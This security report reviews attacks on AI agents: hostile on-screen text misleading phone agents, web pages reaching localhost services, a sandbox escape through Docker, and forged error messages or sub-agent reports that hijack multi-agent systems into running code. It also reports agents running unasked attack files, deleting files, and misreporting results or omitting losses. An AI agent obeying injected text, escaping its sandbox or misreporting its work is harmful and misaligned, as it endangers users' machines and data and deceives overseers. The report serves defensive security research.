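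Twenty trials is also a small number. If an attack succeeds in all 20, a standard 95% confidence interval still allows a true success rate as low as 83%. This matters more for attacks that depend on the model's behaviour than for those that depend on the shell, which parses the same line the same way every time. Zhang and colleagues say they tested whether the attacks were feasible, not how common they would be.

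### How often on-screen text misleads phone agents

*Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents act on misleading text. Its test system, AgentHazard, changes text in real Android apps while an agent is using them. It changes only text that outsiders can normally write, such as posts, messages and file names, so the attacker doesn't need an app on the phone. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete some recipes, but a misleading title leads the agent to conclude that the app is broken and decide to clear the app's data.

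In the revised 2026 results, the misleading text averaged ten tokens. Agents followed it in 42.0% of cases on average during live tasks, and in 36.1% on a fixed collection of screens. The rate was nearly 10% for UI-TARS-1.5, a commercial agent. GPT-5 resisted the text much better than GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues used with three of their five agents. Screenshots helped agents with their normal tasks but also made them easier to mislead.

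Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested agents that mainly read Android's accessibility tree, a structured list of the text and controls in an app. In most of their attacks, they planted text instructing the agent to leave its task, open the phone's settings and report the device's build number. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did all of this.

| Agent | With the model Gemma4:31B | With the model Qwen3.6:35B |
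|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 82.2% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use | 75.0% | 15.0% |

One of their attacks shows how often agents obeyed a hidden instruction, which the faint-text trials don't show. An app displayed harmless text to the user and put an instruction in the accessibility tree without drawing it on the screen. MobileRun carried out the hidden instruction in 95% of trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen, and Mobile-Use did so in 80% and 40%. Also giving MobileRun a screenshot, which didn't contain the instruction, did not reliably prevent the attack. The study ran only five trials of each attack in each configuration, so small differences mean little. It also used a different channel from Zhang and colleagues, so it can't show how often an agent would obey instructions in faint text.

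A low attack success rate on a fixed test may be a poor guide to how often an attacker who adapts will succeed. Jin and colleagues found that ready-made text from AgentHazard and another benchmark misled Gemini-3.1-Pro in 6.8% of tasks. When an automated system rewrote the text based on the agent's responses, with up to 15 evaluations per task, the success rate rose to 85.1%, even though the text appeared at the same points in the tasks. The higher figure is the chance that a persistent attacker finds text that works, not the chance that any one message succeeds.

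An agent can also look safe because it performs tasks poorly. In *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task, so that they could distinguish agents that resisted the attack from agents that couldn't do the task. They tested eight agents, including AppAgent and MobA, in more than 2,000 trials. Fraudulent adverts succeeded over 80% of the time. Du and colleagues call the agents confused deputies, in the broad sense of the term.

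None of these percentages is the chance that text on a phone will run a command on a PC. That chance depends on three things in sequence:

P(command runs) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model copies it into text to type) × P(PC's shell runs it)

Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. The benchmarks offer only indirect evidence about the second step, because an agent can be misled without typing anything, as when it wrongly ends its task, and can type an ampersand without being misled, as when it correctly copies a film title. A better model may reduce the second probability, but the tests with adaptive text suggest it won't reach zero. For text written for the purpose, the third probability was close to 1 in four of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Passing the arguments separately makes this probability zero, however persuasive the text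 on the screen is.

### The same mistakes in Android emulators

Researchers had found several of these faults before phone agents became popular. An Android emulator runs a virtual phone on a PC, and millions of people use one to play mobile games. In 2021, Xu and colleagues examined six popular emulators, including BlueStacks, whose maker claimed 400 million users. The companies had added channels between Windows and the virtual phone for functions such as typing and installing apps. Their software often treated any command on these channels as coming from the user's PC, but an app inside the virtual phone could send the same commands. Xu and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy problem.

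All six emulators came with ADB but without the safeguards that apply on a real phone. None prompted the user to confirm a new connection, four had no way to turn ADB off, and five gave its shell root access. A malicious app inside the virtual phone could connect to ADB and gain far more power than Android normally allows.

Two other faults, both in emulators, closely resemble those in the phone agents. LDPlayer sent typed text by broadcast, which let other apps read it. Several emulators copied an app's installation file into a shared folder before installing it, so a malicious app could replace the file in the gap between copying and installation. Zhang and colleagues later used the same kind of gap to change screenshots.

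BlueStacks required a secret token with some commands. Its developers had added the token to block fake commands from the PC, but they stored it where any app in the virtual phone, including a malicious one, could read it.

Most of the access that Xu and colleagues gained was limited to the emulator. One exception was MuMu, which shared the whole Windows folder containing an installation file, exposing the user's other files in that folder. Phone agents add a new danger because the PC runs a program that builds commands from text it reads from the phone.

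Three of the companies responded positively. MuMu's developers confirmed the flaws and planned patches, while the developers of BlueStacks and LDPlayer said they would improve their products. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that proposed turning ADB off automatically when idle, restricting its functions and checking who uses its server. An agent could apply the idle shutoff by enabling ADB only while it has a task, but that wouldn't protect the PC during the task.

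### The proposed fixes and the developers' response

Zhang and colleagues consider the command injection entirely preventable if orchestrators pass arguments separately. They recommend streaming screenshots, as MobA does, or taking several in quick succession and comparing them. To protect typed text, a developer can address the broadcast to one app or restrict it to apps signed with the developer's key. These are ordinary programming changes that don't depend on the model's judgement.

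The attacks on what the agent sees are harder to stop. Increasing a screenshot's contrast may expose faint text, but the researchers expect it to miss some hidden content. An orchestrator could cover the corners of each image, which they call a workaround because the mismatch comes from the phone's hardware. It could also check which app is in front before and after each action, and stop if an unexpected one appears. That would help against a fake login page, but Android gives these agents no trusted mark for telling a real page from a copy.

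The paper suggests isolating shared memory and deleting temporary files to defend against a malicious accessibility service that reads typed text. Neither measure would stop the attack, because the service receives the text from Android itself.

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions can also fail if the model decides which actions are sensitive, because a false screen can lead it to treat a dangerous action as routine. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose requesting confirmation based on what the action does, regardless of how the model interprets the screen. They did not measure how well any of these defences work.

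The researchers struggled to report the flaws because the open-source projects fell outside the usual scope of the security teams at companies they contacted, including Tencent and Alibaba, and the projects' own pages had no private channel for security reports. They sent detailed reports through public contacts and third-party services, and allowed 90 days before publication where they could. They promised to report any fixes in later versions of the paper, which so far lists none from the five projects.

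## How can a web page reach services on the machine where the agent runs?

Developers often run small services on their own computers, such as a test website, a database or a debugging panel. Many of these services accept connections only at localhost, also called the loopback address, which other machines can't reach, so developers tend not to require a login. This is risky when an agent browses the web on the same computer, because its browser runs code from untrusted pages on a machine where that code can reach those services. In AutoJack, an attack that Microsoft's researchers described in June 2026, an agent only had to load a web page for the page to start a program on the developer's machine.

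### Why developers trust localhost

A localhost connection shows that a request came from the same machine, but not who caused it. On a single-user computer, this distinction rarely seemed to matter. Mozilla's *Security aspects of the Remote Agent*, which covers controlling Firefox remotely, assumes that little can protect a user's secrets once an attacker has shell access to that user's account. By that reasoning, requiring a login for a local debugging tool would mostly inconvenience its owner.

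Ordinary browsing already weakens this assumption, because a web page runs a stranger's code on the visitor's computer. Browsers stop that code from reading most responses from other sites, but they have traditionally let it send many requests, including to localhost. The limit on reading doesn't cover WebSockets, connections that stay open in both directions. For these, the browser adds an Origin header that names the page's site and that the page can't alter, but the service has to check it.

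An agent increases this exposure because it may open many pages without anyone watching, follow links from strangers, and run on the machine where its developer is testing unfinished tools.

### What a browser's debugging interface exposes

The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) is the interface behind Chrome's developer tools, and many agents use it to drive their browsers. Like ADB on a phone, it gives an outside program extensive control. The program can read pages, run scripts in them, click, type, watch network traffic and copy cookies, the data that keeps a user signed in. Someone with those cookies can often use the accounts without a password.

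Firefox offers similar powers through another protocol, WebDriver BiDi. The interface is off unless someone starts the browser with a special option, and it accepts connections only from the same machine. By default, it also refuses any connection that has an Origin header. Browsers add that header to every WebSocket connection from a page, so this blocks all web pages, even local ones. Firefox also checks the Host header, which contains the address the client meant to reach. This stops an attacker who points their own domain name at the visitor's machine to disguise a local connection.

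Neither check stops an ordinary program on the same machine, which can leave out the Origin header. The interface has no login, which Mozilla considers acceptable in an isolated test environment but not on an untrusted network. An agent that can run code may therefore be able to connect, and a stranger whose text steers the agent could then use the interface without shell access.

Chrome relies more on the user's consent. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) announced an option, planned for Chrome 145, that lets a coding agent attach to a browser session the user already has open. The agent can then work on pages that require signing in. Remote debugging is off by default. Once the user turns it on, Chrome asks for permission each time the agent's connector requests a session and shows a banner during the session.

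The permission covers the whole session rather than individual actions. A hostile page that the agent reads later can therefore steer it to act in any account the user is signed in to. By default, Google's connector instead opens a separate browser profile, which keeps the agent away from the user's existing logins but may require the user to sign in again.

Browsers built into coding tools can lack some of the protections of a normal browser. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers inside Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. According to KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), each tool gave its browser abilities that a normal browser would never allow a web page. Zorz (2026) reports in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that a single file could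 read a developer's whole disk in VS Code and Codex, and that neither tool had a patch at the time. KIberblick calls Forever Security's report partly advertising because the company sells monitoring for AI agents, but finds the technical details well documented.

### How AutoJack worked

AutoGen Studio is a prototyping interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for building multi-agent systems. It can connect agents to tools through MCP. Some of these tools are local programs, which the development version of AutoGen Studio started through a WebSocket on localhost.

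The researchers built a small agent that summarizes web pages and ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio. They gave it the address of a hostile page. The agent's browser loaded the page, a script on the page connected to the WebSocket, and AutoGen Studio opened the calculator on the developer's desktop. Microsoft attributes the result to three separate weaknesses:

| Weakness | What it contributed | What the maintainers changed |
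|---|---|---|
| The origin check accepted anything that appeared to come from localhost | The page could connect | Microsoft describes no change |
| The login check skipped MCP connections | The page needed no credentials | MCP connections now go through the normal login |
| The caller chose the program to start | The connection could start any program | The server stores the program's details beforehand, and the WebSocket accepts only an identifier for them |

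Microsoft's explanation of how a web page gets past the origin check is incomplete. Microsoft says the check would stop a hostile site in a person's browser but not in an agent's, because whatever the agent's browser loads inherits the machine's local identity. But a browser normally sets the Origin header from the page's address, not from the computer it runs on, so a page from another site should fail the check in both browsers. Microsoft reports that its page passed, but doesn't explain how the header came to contain a local address. Its account also mentions agents that run code. The weakness is easier to understand in that case, because an ordinary program can set the header to any value.

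Turning on the login in AutoGen Studio protected most of the application but not the one connection that could start programs. The shared login check works well for ordinary web requests but not for WebSockets, so the developers exempted the MCP addresses from it. They expected the code behind those addresses to do its own check, but it never did.

Microsoft classifies the last weakness as a form of command injection, but the usual fix of handling the program's name and its arguments separately would not have helped. AutoGen Studio already did this, unlike the vulnerable phone agents. The mistake was letting any caller specify which program to run and with what arguments.

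A working login would have stopped the page even with a weak origin check. A list of approved programs would have prevented the page from running a program of the attacker's choice, though the page could still have connected. Microsoft recommends such a list to developers of other agents but doesn't mention one among AutoGen Studio's fixes. The new login requirement doesn't protect people who run AutoGen Studio with its login turned off, which is one of the four available settings.

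### Why a more cautious model would not have helped

Once the browser had loaded the page, the attack didn't depend on the model. The page's script connected before the model had any reason to read the page, and it would have worked even if the page contained no instructions for the model. A model that recognized the page as hostile and refused to summarize it would not have prevented the connection.

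Prompt injection may still lead the agent to the page, but the user can also supply the address, as in Microsoft's demonstration, where the task was to open the page. Microsoft sells a filter called Prompt Shields that scans for injected instructions. The company says the filter may catch text that sends the agent to a hostile page but doesn't intercept the script that runs afterwards.

Containing the attack required restricting which local services the agent's browser could reach. Restricting which files the browser could open or which programs it could launch would not have worked, because AutoGen Studio, not the browser, started the calculator.

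### Who was exposed

Microsoft says its researchers found the problem during development and that no release on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, contained the flawed WebSocket. They inspected version 0.4.2.2, the stable release at the time, and did not find it there. By Microsoft's account, only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its GitHub source code before the fix were at risk.

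The Hacker News checked PyPI and found the flawed code in two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Nobody had withdrawn them, and PyPI had no fixed version, so anyone who had installed one had to get the fixed code from GitHub. The two accounts agree about the stable release, but Microsoft's broader statement is true only if pre-releases don't count. The difference affects few people, because Python's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one.

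Neither account estimates how many people installed the flawed code. The Hacker News adds that Microsoft presented AutoJack as research and reported no real attacks.

### The Docker service next to the sandbox

Like a script on a web page, a coding agent can contact a local service, and it can do so directly, even from inside a sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, July 2026) describes this problem in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI on Macs. Their sandboxes blocked everything by default except what the agent needed, and let it write only to its project and to temporary folders. But the agent could still run programs and read files, and if the user had turned on network access, it could also connect to Docker.

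Docker runs software in containers, isolated packages that share the machine's operating-system kernel. A background service, or daemon, creates the containers on request. Other programs reach it through a socket, a connection point on the same machine. As AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains, the daemon runs as root and can share any folder on the host with a container, so Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control it.

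Lisichkin had the agents use Docker to create a container that could read and change files throughout the Mac user's home directory, including SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and browser data. The agents themselves never wrote outside their permitted folders, because Docker did it for them. Docker was therefore a confused deputy, even under a narrow definition of the term.

Unlike AutoJack, this attack depends on the model, because the agent has to send the requests to Docker. Lisichkin gave the agents explicit instructions and says the same instructions could be in a project's documentation or a code comment. He doesn't report how often an agent would follow instructions in those places.

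The three vendors responded differently to nearly the same report. Cursor rated the problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid a bounty, but classified the report as informational and declined to assign a CVE. It said Codex's current permissions deny access to such sockets unless the user explicitly allows one. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risks. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), an overview of the series, lists the whole finding as fixed, but Lisichkin's fuller account reports a fix only for Cursor.

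OpenAI is right that the default settings matter, but a user might turn on network access to let an agent download a software library without expecting this to give it control of Docker. macOS treats a connection to Docker's socket as a network operation, so a single setting can allow both. A separate permission for local sockets makes the choice clear, whereas a warning in the documentation leaves the connection open for anyone who misses it. AkitaOnRails made a similar change to AI-Jail, a tool for isolating agents, which now displays a warning and provides Docker access only if the user turns it on.

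Some coding agents need Docker to build and test software. Docker recommends giving such an agent its own daemon inside a very small virtual machine. Its documentation says ordinary containers can't safely isolate an agent that needs its own daemon, because they share the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, the agent can fully control its own daemon without reaching the one on the user's computer.

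Besides Docker, Cohen and colleagues mention package managers, local databases and phone emulators as possible ways out of a sandbox. The rest of their series is mainly about files that a sandboxed agent writes and another program later trusts. Their employer, Pillar Security, sells software that monitors for this.

### What a login would and would not fix

An earlier flaw in the MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers from MCP's creator, Anthropic, would have been fixed by a login. Oligo Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes the tool's two parts, a web interface for the developer and a local proxy that connects the interface to MCP servers. Versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two, according to *CVE-2025-49596*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. The proxy therefore started programs without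 verifying who had sent the request.

Tenable, a security company that investigated the flaw, says an attacker could take over a developer's machine if the developer merely visited a malicious website. The attack didn't need an agent, so trusting localhost was already dangerous for someone using an ordinary browser. The Inspector had more than 38,000 downloads a week.

Cohen's *Inspecting the Inspector*, published in November 2026, reports remote code execution in the same tool, which means an outsider can run code on the machine. The missing login that explains the 2025 flaw may not explain this one.

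Restricting a service to localhost is still worthwhile. MCPJam Inspector, a similar tool from another developer, also started programs without checking the caller, and it also accepted connections from other machines. OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates this as worse than the official Inspector's 2025 flaw because an attacker could connect directly, without getting the user to open a link. Microsoft advises people to keep AutoGen Studio on localhost and block outside connections with a firewall. This protects against other machines, but it wouldn't have stopped AutoJack, which connected from the same machine.

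A service can have a login and still let strangers in. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, had a login, but its default settings gave anonymous callers a session with full administrative rights. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes IBM's October 2026 disclosure of the flaw. Earlier fixes had made the credentials expire sooner, but Langflow still gave them to anyone who asked.

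Even a sound login can't stop an attacker who works through the user's own session. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, Forever Security, November 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature that sends tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on a computer. A browser extension that could control the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on another one signed in to the same account. Checking the session again wouldn't have revealed that the extension, not the user, had sent the task, because the session was genuine. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features allow the same kind of control.

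The Docker finding has a similar limit. A password on the daemon would keep out an agent that didn't have it, but not an agent that was given the password to build software and then followed instructions in a stranger's text.

All these services could start programs or change files on the host, and they accepted or rejected each request based on where it came from or whose session it used. Two further measures don't depend on that check. The agent's browser can run in a separate container or virtual machine, which normally has its own localhost, so a page loaded there can't reach the developer's services at the usual address. Microsoft also suggests running the browser under a separate user account, which limits the files it can reach. But accounts on one machine usually share localhost, so this wouldn't block the connection by itself.

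The other measure is to limit what the service can do. If AutoGen Studio could start only the MCP tools its developer had approved, a page that got past the login could still start one of those tools at the wrong moment, but not any other program.

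## How does a tool's output become an order that the orchestrator follows?

A hostile web page can also damage the host by steering the model, without connecting to any local service. A browsing tool returns the page's text as output, and the model may take that text as a reason to run a program. This works partly because the prompt doesn't reliably record who wrote what. The problem gets worse when one agent reads the page and another decides what to do next, because the second agent sees only the first agent's report. In experiments published in 2025, attacks of this kind led systems built on GPT-4o to run hostile code in 58 to 90% of trials.

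### The label on a tool's output

When a browsing tool returns a page, the orchestrator adds the text to the prompt under a label that marks it as tool output. The label identifies the tool but not who wrote the text. Emails from the user's manager and from a stranger get the same label, and a search tool may return text from ten authors under one label.

The label also affects models less than their developers intended. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the labels for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They ran it on a short conversation about gardening in which every passage had the user's label.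 The probe still gave the passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, the same as when they had the correct label.

The same confusion affects what agents do. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a shell and a file of secrets, then asked it to summarize a web page that contained a hidden order to upload the file. A fake user command worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on one. Adding invented reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to 56 to 70% on every model. In a related chat test, absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones, but rewriting the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. All six were OpenAI models from 2025.

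### How a report gains standing

Many systems divide a task among several agents. One model, here called the lead agent, plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents that browse the web, read files or run code. Papers on these systems usually call the lead agent the orchestrator, but in this report "orchestrator" still means the ordinary program that runs the loop.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information that agents exchange, both of which arrive as text. Data is the content itself, such as the text of a file. Metadata is information about the work, such as progress updates and error messages, which the lead agent uses to decide which agent to call next.

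Suppose a page contains a fake error message and a supposed fix. An honest sub-agent may report that it couldn't open the page and pass on the fix. The lead agent has no particular reason to doubt a status report from its own sub-agent, and it may never see the page. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because a stranger's request now looks like the trusted output of a trusted agent. They call the whole attack control-flow hijacking, because it changes which agent acts next.

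### The 2025 experiments

The researchers tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, or on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, though only the OpenAI models worked with CrewAI. In the main test, a user asked for the contents of a web page. The page led the system to a file with a false error message, according to which the system had to run a program to get the contents. The program would have given the attacker a command line on the machine.

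The experiment covered three versions of the error and two wordings of the user's request, with ten trials per combination. A trial counted as a success when the system tried to run the program. A modified code-running agent then wrote a marker to a file instead of running the program.

| Framework and arrangement | GPT-4o | Published average over models | Mean of the published per-model figures |
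|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 64% | 70% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 58% | 77% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 45% | 49% |

The paper's first version summarizes the results as 45 to 64%, the range of the averages across models. In the same experiment, the range for GPT-4o alone is 58 to 90%.

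The averages for AutoGen's three arrangements were also probably swapped by accident between two attacks. Those given for the web attack match the per-model results of an attack that used a file already on the user's computer, and those given for the file attack match the web results. If they were swapped, the averages for the web attack range from about 45 to 77%.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on how it was delivered. When one page held both the false error and the program, the attack's average success rate against AutoGen fell to around 20%. A screenshot of the page, with no text for software to extract, still worked in about 30% of trials. With CrewAI and GPT-4o, a web page caused the system to send out a user's personal data in 27% of trials, even though this took more steps.

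Two comparisons show how much the disguise mattered. Three older prompt injection templates succeeded in only 0 or 1% of trials. When the user asked directly for such a program, GPT-4o never ran one and refused outright in 72% of trials, so a stranger's web page could get the system to do something that a direct request from its user could not.

Triedman and colleagues argue that hijacking differs from prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents. The security company Trail of Bits, which later reproduced the attack, calls it a variant of prompt injection. That description fits better, since the models still mistake text they read for instructions. The older templates failed on the same multi-agent systems, so the comparison shows that false errors work better than those templates, but not how much the handover between agents contributed.

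### Why each agent's caution did not protect the whole

An agent can resist an obvious injection and still help carry out a hijacking, because its own step looks reasonable and doesn't require it to knowingly obey an outsider. The sub-agent reads a file and reports an error. The lead agent looks for a way around the error, which is its job. The agent that runs code then receives an instruction from the lead agent, as it normally does.

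One agent's warning or refusal may not stop an attack. In several CrewAI trials, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the lead agent, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen trial, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent worked around the refusal by writing a hostile program of its own, and the code-running agent executed it despite a comment in the program not to.

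One system ran an attack file even without a hostile page. After correctly describing a harmless file, it explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

Adding an agent to check the work may not help if that agent reads the same hostile text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which a user asked for programming advice from a local page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The first sub-agent deleted the file and returned the advice. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the result, also fetched the page, confirmed the headings and topics, and carried out the deletion too. The lead agent accepted both reports, and its final answer didn't mention the missing file. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

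### Do newer models still accept such reports?

The models in the 2025 experiments are now more than two years old, so their success rates can't be taken as a forecast for current models. The closest study to a repeat on 2026 models measures wrong answers instead of code execution. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on questions about 180 fictional facts. The answers were in a folder of files where the researchers had planted forged records. Each forgery normally had two warning signs: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

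The lead agent searched the files itself in one condition and had to rely on a sub-agent running a cheaper model in the other. The lead agents were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and the sub-agents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra.

| Product and type of forgery | Wrong answers when the lead agent read the files | Wrong answers when a weaker sub-agent read them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert's note | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
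| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Claude Code, false correction notice | 31 of 180 | 128 of 180 |
| Codex, false expert's note | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 of 180 | 122 of 180 |
| Codex, false correction notice | 172 of 180 | 180 of 180 |

Explicit instructions planted in the files failed everywhere the researchers tried them. The forgeries worked because they looked like records and contained no explicit instructions. They are more like the false error messages of 2025 than traditional injected commands.

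The results for Codex show that strong lead agents reliably catch only some forgeries when they read the files themselves, although Wang and Mannby emphasize that such agents almost never err. When Wang and Mannby removed the two warning signs from the correction notice, both products gave the wrong answer in at least 173 of 180 cases, with or without a sub-agent. Delegation causes harm when a less careful agent reads a forgery that a more careful one would have caught.

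In the controls, where the files contained no forgery, delegation caused no wrong answers. When the sub-agent was as capable as the lead agent, the expert's note fooled Claude Code in none of 180 cases and Codex in one.

Haiku's reports also left out evidence. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 trials, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. Opus adopted the false answer in 21 of those 96 trials and in 54 of the 84 where the report didn't mention the problem. The researchers didn't control what Haiku included, so the omission may not explain the whole difference.

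In a separate, more direct test of standing, models accepted a forged report as true in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when the identical report arrived as a message from a fellow agent. The route alone therefore affects how often models accept a report. This is a problem for any filter that inspects content only when it enters from outside, since a sub-agent's report comes from inside the system.

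These results show that a stronger lead agent doesn't make up for a weaker one that reads on its behalf. But simply telling the lead agent that the files might be unreliable cut wrong answers from 15 of 40 to 1 of 40, and requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record cut them to 3 of 40. The attack also failed in a code repository, where checking a claim takes a single search, so the results don't imply that current coding agents would run a stranger's program as often as GPT-4o did.

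Newer models can also give a sub-agent more authority than its role allows. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as lead agents in a simulated system with nine sub-agents, each limited to one service, such as payments or messages. A malicious sub-agent tried to join tasks outside its role. With GPT-5.6-Sol playing every agent, it succeeded in 83% of later tasks just by claiming that its role had grown. Gemini-3.6-Flash accepted that claim alone in only 16% of cases, but the sub-agent succeeded in 99% when it invented a history of such work.

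This attacker is stronger than a web page's author because it controls a sub-agent. The lead agent had no reliable way to check a claim about authority that arrived in a sub-agent's report. A warning in GPT-5.6-Sol's instructions reduced the success rate of bare claims of authority from 83% to 26%, but it hardly affected attempts to pass off new work as part of an existing task. Zhang, Dong and colleagues conclude that such systems need explicit mechanisms to enforce the limits of each agent's authority.

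### Why asking another model is an unreliable check

One popular defence has a model check whether each call between agents is related to the user's goal and likely to further it. LlamaFirewall, a security tool from Meta, works this way. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues got around such checks even when advanced models performed them.

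The false error shows why this is a poor question to ask. If the user wants to see a file and, according to the error report, the file opens only when someone runs it, then running it is related to the goal and seems likely to further it. The reviewer would have to know that the error is false, but Jha and colleagues point out that the reviewer sees only part of what has happened. They add that definitions of a step that serves the task are brittle. They also see a basic conflict between safety and usefulness. A lead agent is useful because it can respond to unexpected problems with unplanned steps, and a hijacking looks like such a response.

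An alternative defense, ControlValve, generates a graph of permitted calls between agents, then blocks any call that isn't in the graph. The idea comes from control-flow integrity, a protection that lets a program jump only to destinations listed in advance. For a request to summarize a web page, the graph could let the lead agent call the browsing agent but contain no route to the agent that runs code. A false error message might still convince the lead agent to call the code-running agent, but ControlValve would block the call.

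Some tasks, such as finding a program online and installing it, require the graph to let the system run code after browsing, even though that route is dangerous. ControlValve therefore adds rules about the context in which each call is allowed. It generates these rules automatically, without worked examples, so the protection on a permitted route depends on the quality of those rules. The graph must also be complete before any agent reads outside content, or that content could influence the graph.

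A graph also does not check whether a report is true. The forged records in Wang and Mannby's tests would pass, because the right agents made the right calls, even though the answer they returned was wrong. Restricting calls limits what a false report can trigger, which matters most for the controller machine.

### The two agents in Google's repository

In June 2026, Dan Lisichkin found a similar hand-over in the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. The flaw was in the agents that helped run the repository, not in the toolkit. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two agents with different levels of trust.

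One agent sorted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Anyone could submit one, so the agent read text from strangers, but it could only view, label and comment on the requests. A second agent had more power and started only when a trusted member or collaborator asked for it in a comment. Google's staff had connected the first agent to an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so its comments passed the check on who could start the second agent.

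Lisichkin tested the link in a replica of the repository. The sorting agent ignored his first attempts but complied when he presented the request as part of the project's normal review procedure. Its comment started the second agent, which then followed instructions from an outsider. That agent's settings did not restrict its tools, so it could run shell commands and expose its access token.

The check verified who had posted the comment, when it should have verified who had caused it to be posted. This is a confused deputy even in the narrow sense, because the first agent had the right to start the second agent and the outsider did not. The instruction's origin was lost twice, first in the model's context and then in GitHub's record of the comment's author. A more accurate label in the prompt would not have fixed the second loss. Giving the first agent an account without collaborator status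 would have blocked this route, however persuasive the pull request was.

With the stolen token, an attacker could have edited other people's comments and posted approvals from the repository's automation account. But a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code. Google declined to pay a reward because the attack relied on deceiving a person, though it credited Lisichkin and made the repository more secure.

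Soon after the first discovery, the repository gained another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed reports from the public and could start the other, which wrote fixes. The second agent held a long-lived token for the collaborator account and a key to a Google Cloud account. Lisichkin showed that an attacker could use a public report to steal the token. Google said that the attacker would still have had to get past a further internal review to change the published code, and that the key belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub. The workflows were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July.

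Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The configuration was real, but he demonstrated the first route in a replica, and he doesn't report that anyone used either route to harm the project.

### Keeping the check outside the agents

A year earlier, Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) demonstrated hijacking in a set of small systems that the company built with Google's toolkit. The company gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that hijacking can happen but not how often. Their main lesson is that a high-privilege agent shouldn't trust a low-privilege agent's output until something has validated it.

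Trail of Bits suggests attaching a record of its source to each input and adding to that record as the input passes between agents. Code outside the model could then block any step that the source isn't authorized to trigger. In Google's repository, such a record would have linked the comment to an outsider's pull request, whichever account posted it. Signed messages alone would be weaker, because a signature identifies the agent that sent a report but not who wrote the page that the report drew on.

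In another demonstration, a browsing agent had a security tool that used a model to inspect web content. The attack text was in the web address that the user supplied, so the tool never inspected it. An agent can also misreport whether a check succeeded. The company therefore recommends putting security checks in the orchestration layer instead of in any one agent.

An attack saved in an agent's memory can take effect later. In a third demonstration, one page led the browsing agent to save a false user preference about handling code. When the user later visited a second page, the saved preference caused the browsing agent to pass code from that page to the code-execution agent. Trail of Bits recommends limiting memory to approved values where possible. A weather agent, for instance, needs to store only whether its user prefers Celsius or Fahrenheit.

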